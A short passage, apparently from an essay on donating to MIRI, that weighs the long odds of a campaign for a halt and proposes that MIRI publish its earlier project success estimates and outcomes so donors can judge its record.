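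A campaign for a halt is bound to be a long shot, and telling cautious donors to go elsewhere is honest. Donors who accept the high variance still have reason to look at MIRI's record. Investors in new companies expect most of them to fail, so they judge a fund by the results of all its investments together. MIRI has existed since 2000 and has tried enough projects for donors to judge it in a similar way.

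MIRI may already have some of the information donors need. The employee said that MIRI's staff are fairly accurate at estimating a project's chance of success. Donors could check this if MIRI published the estimates it made before each project began, what it had counted as success, and what happened. It could leave out details of any project it considered dangerous to describe.
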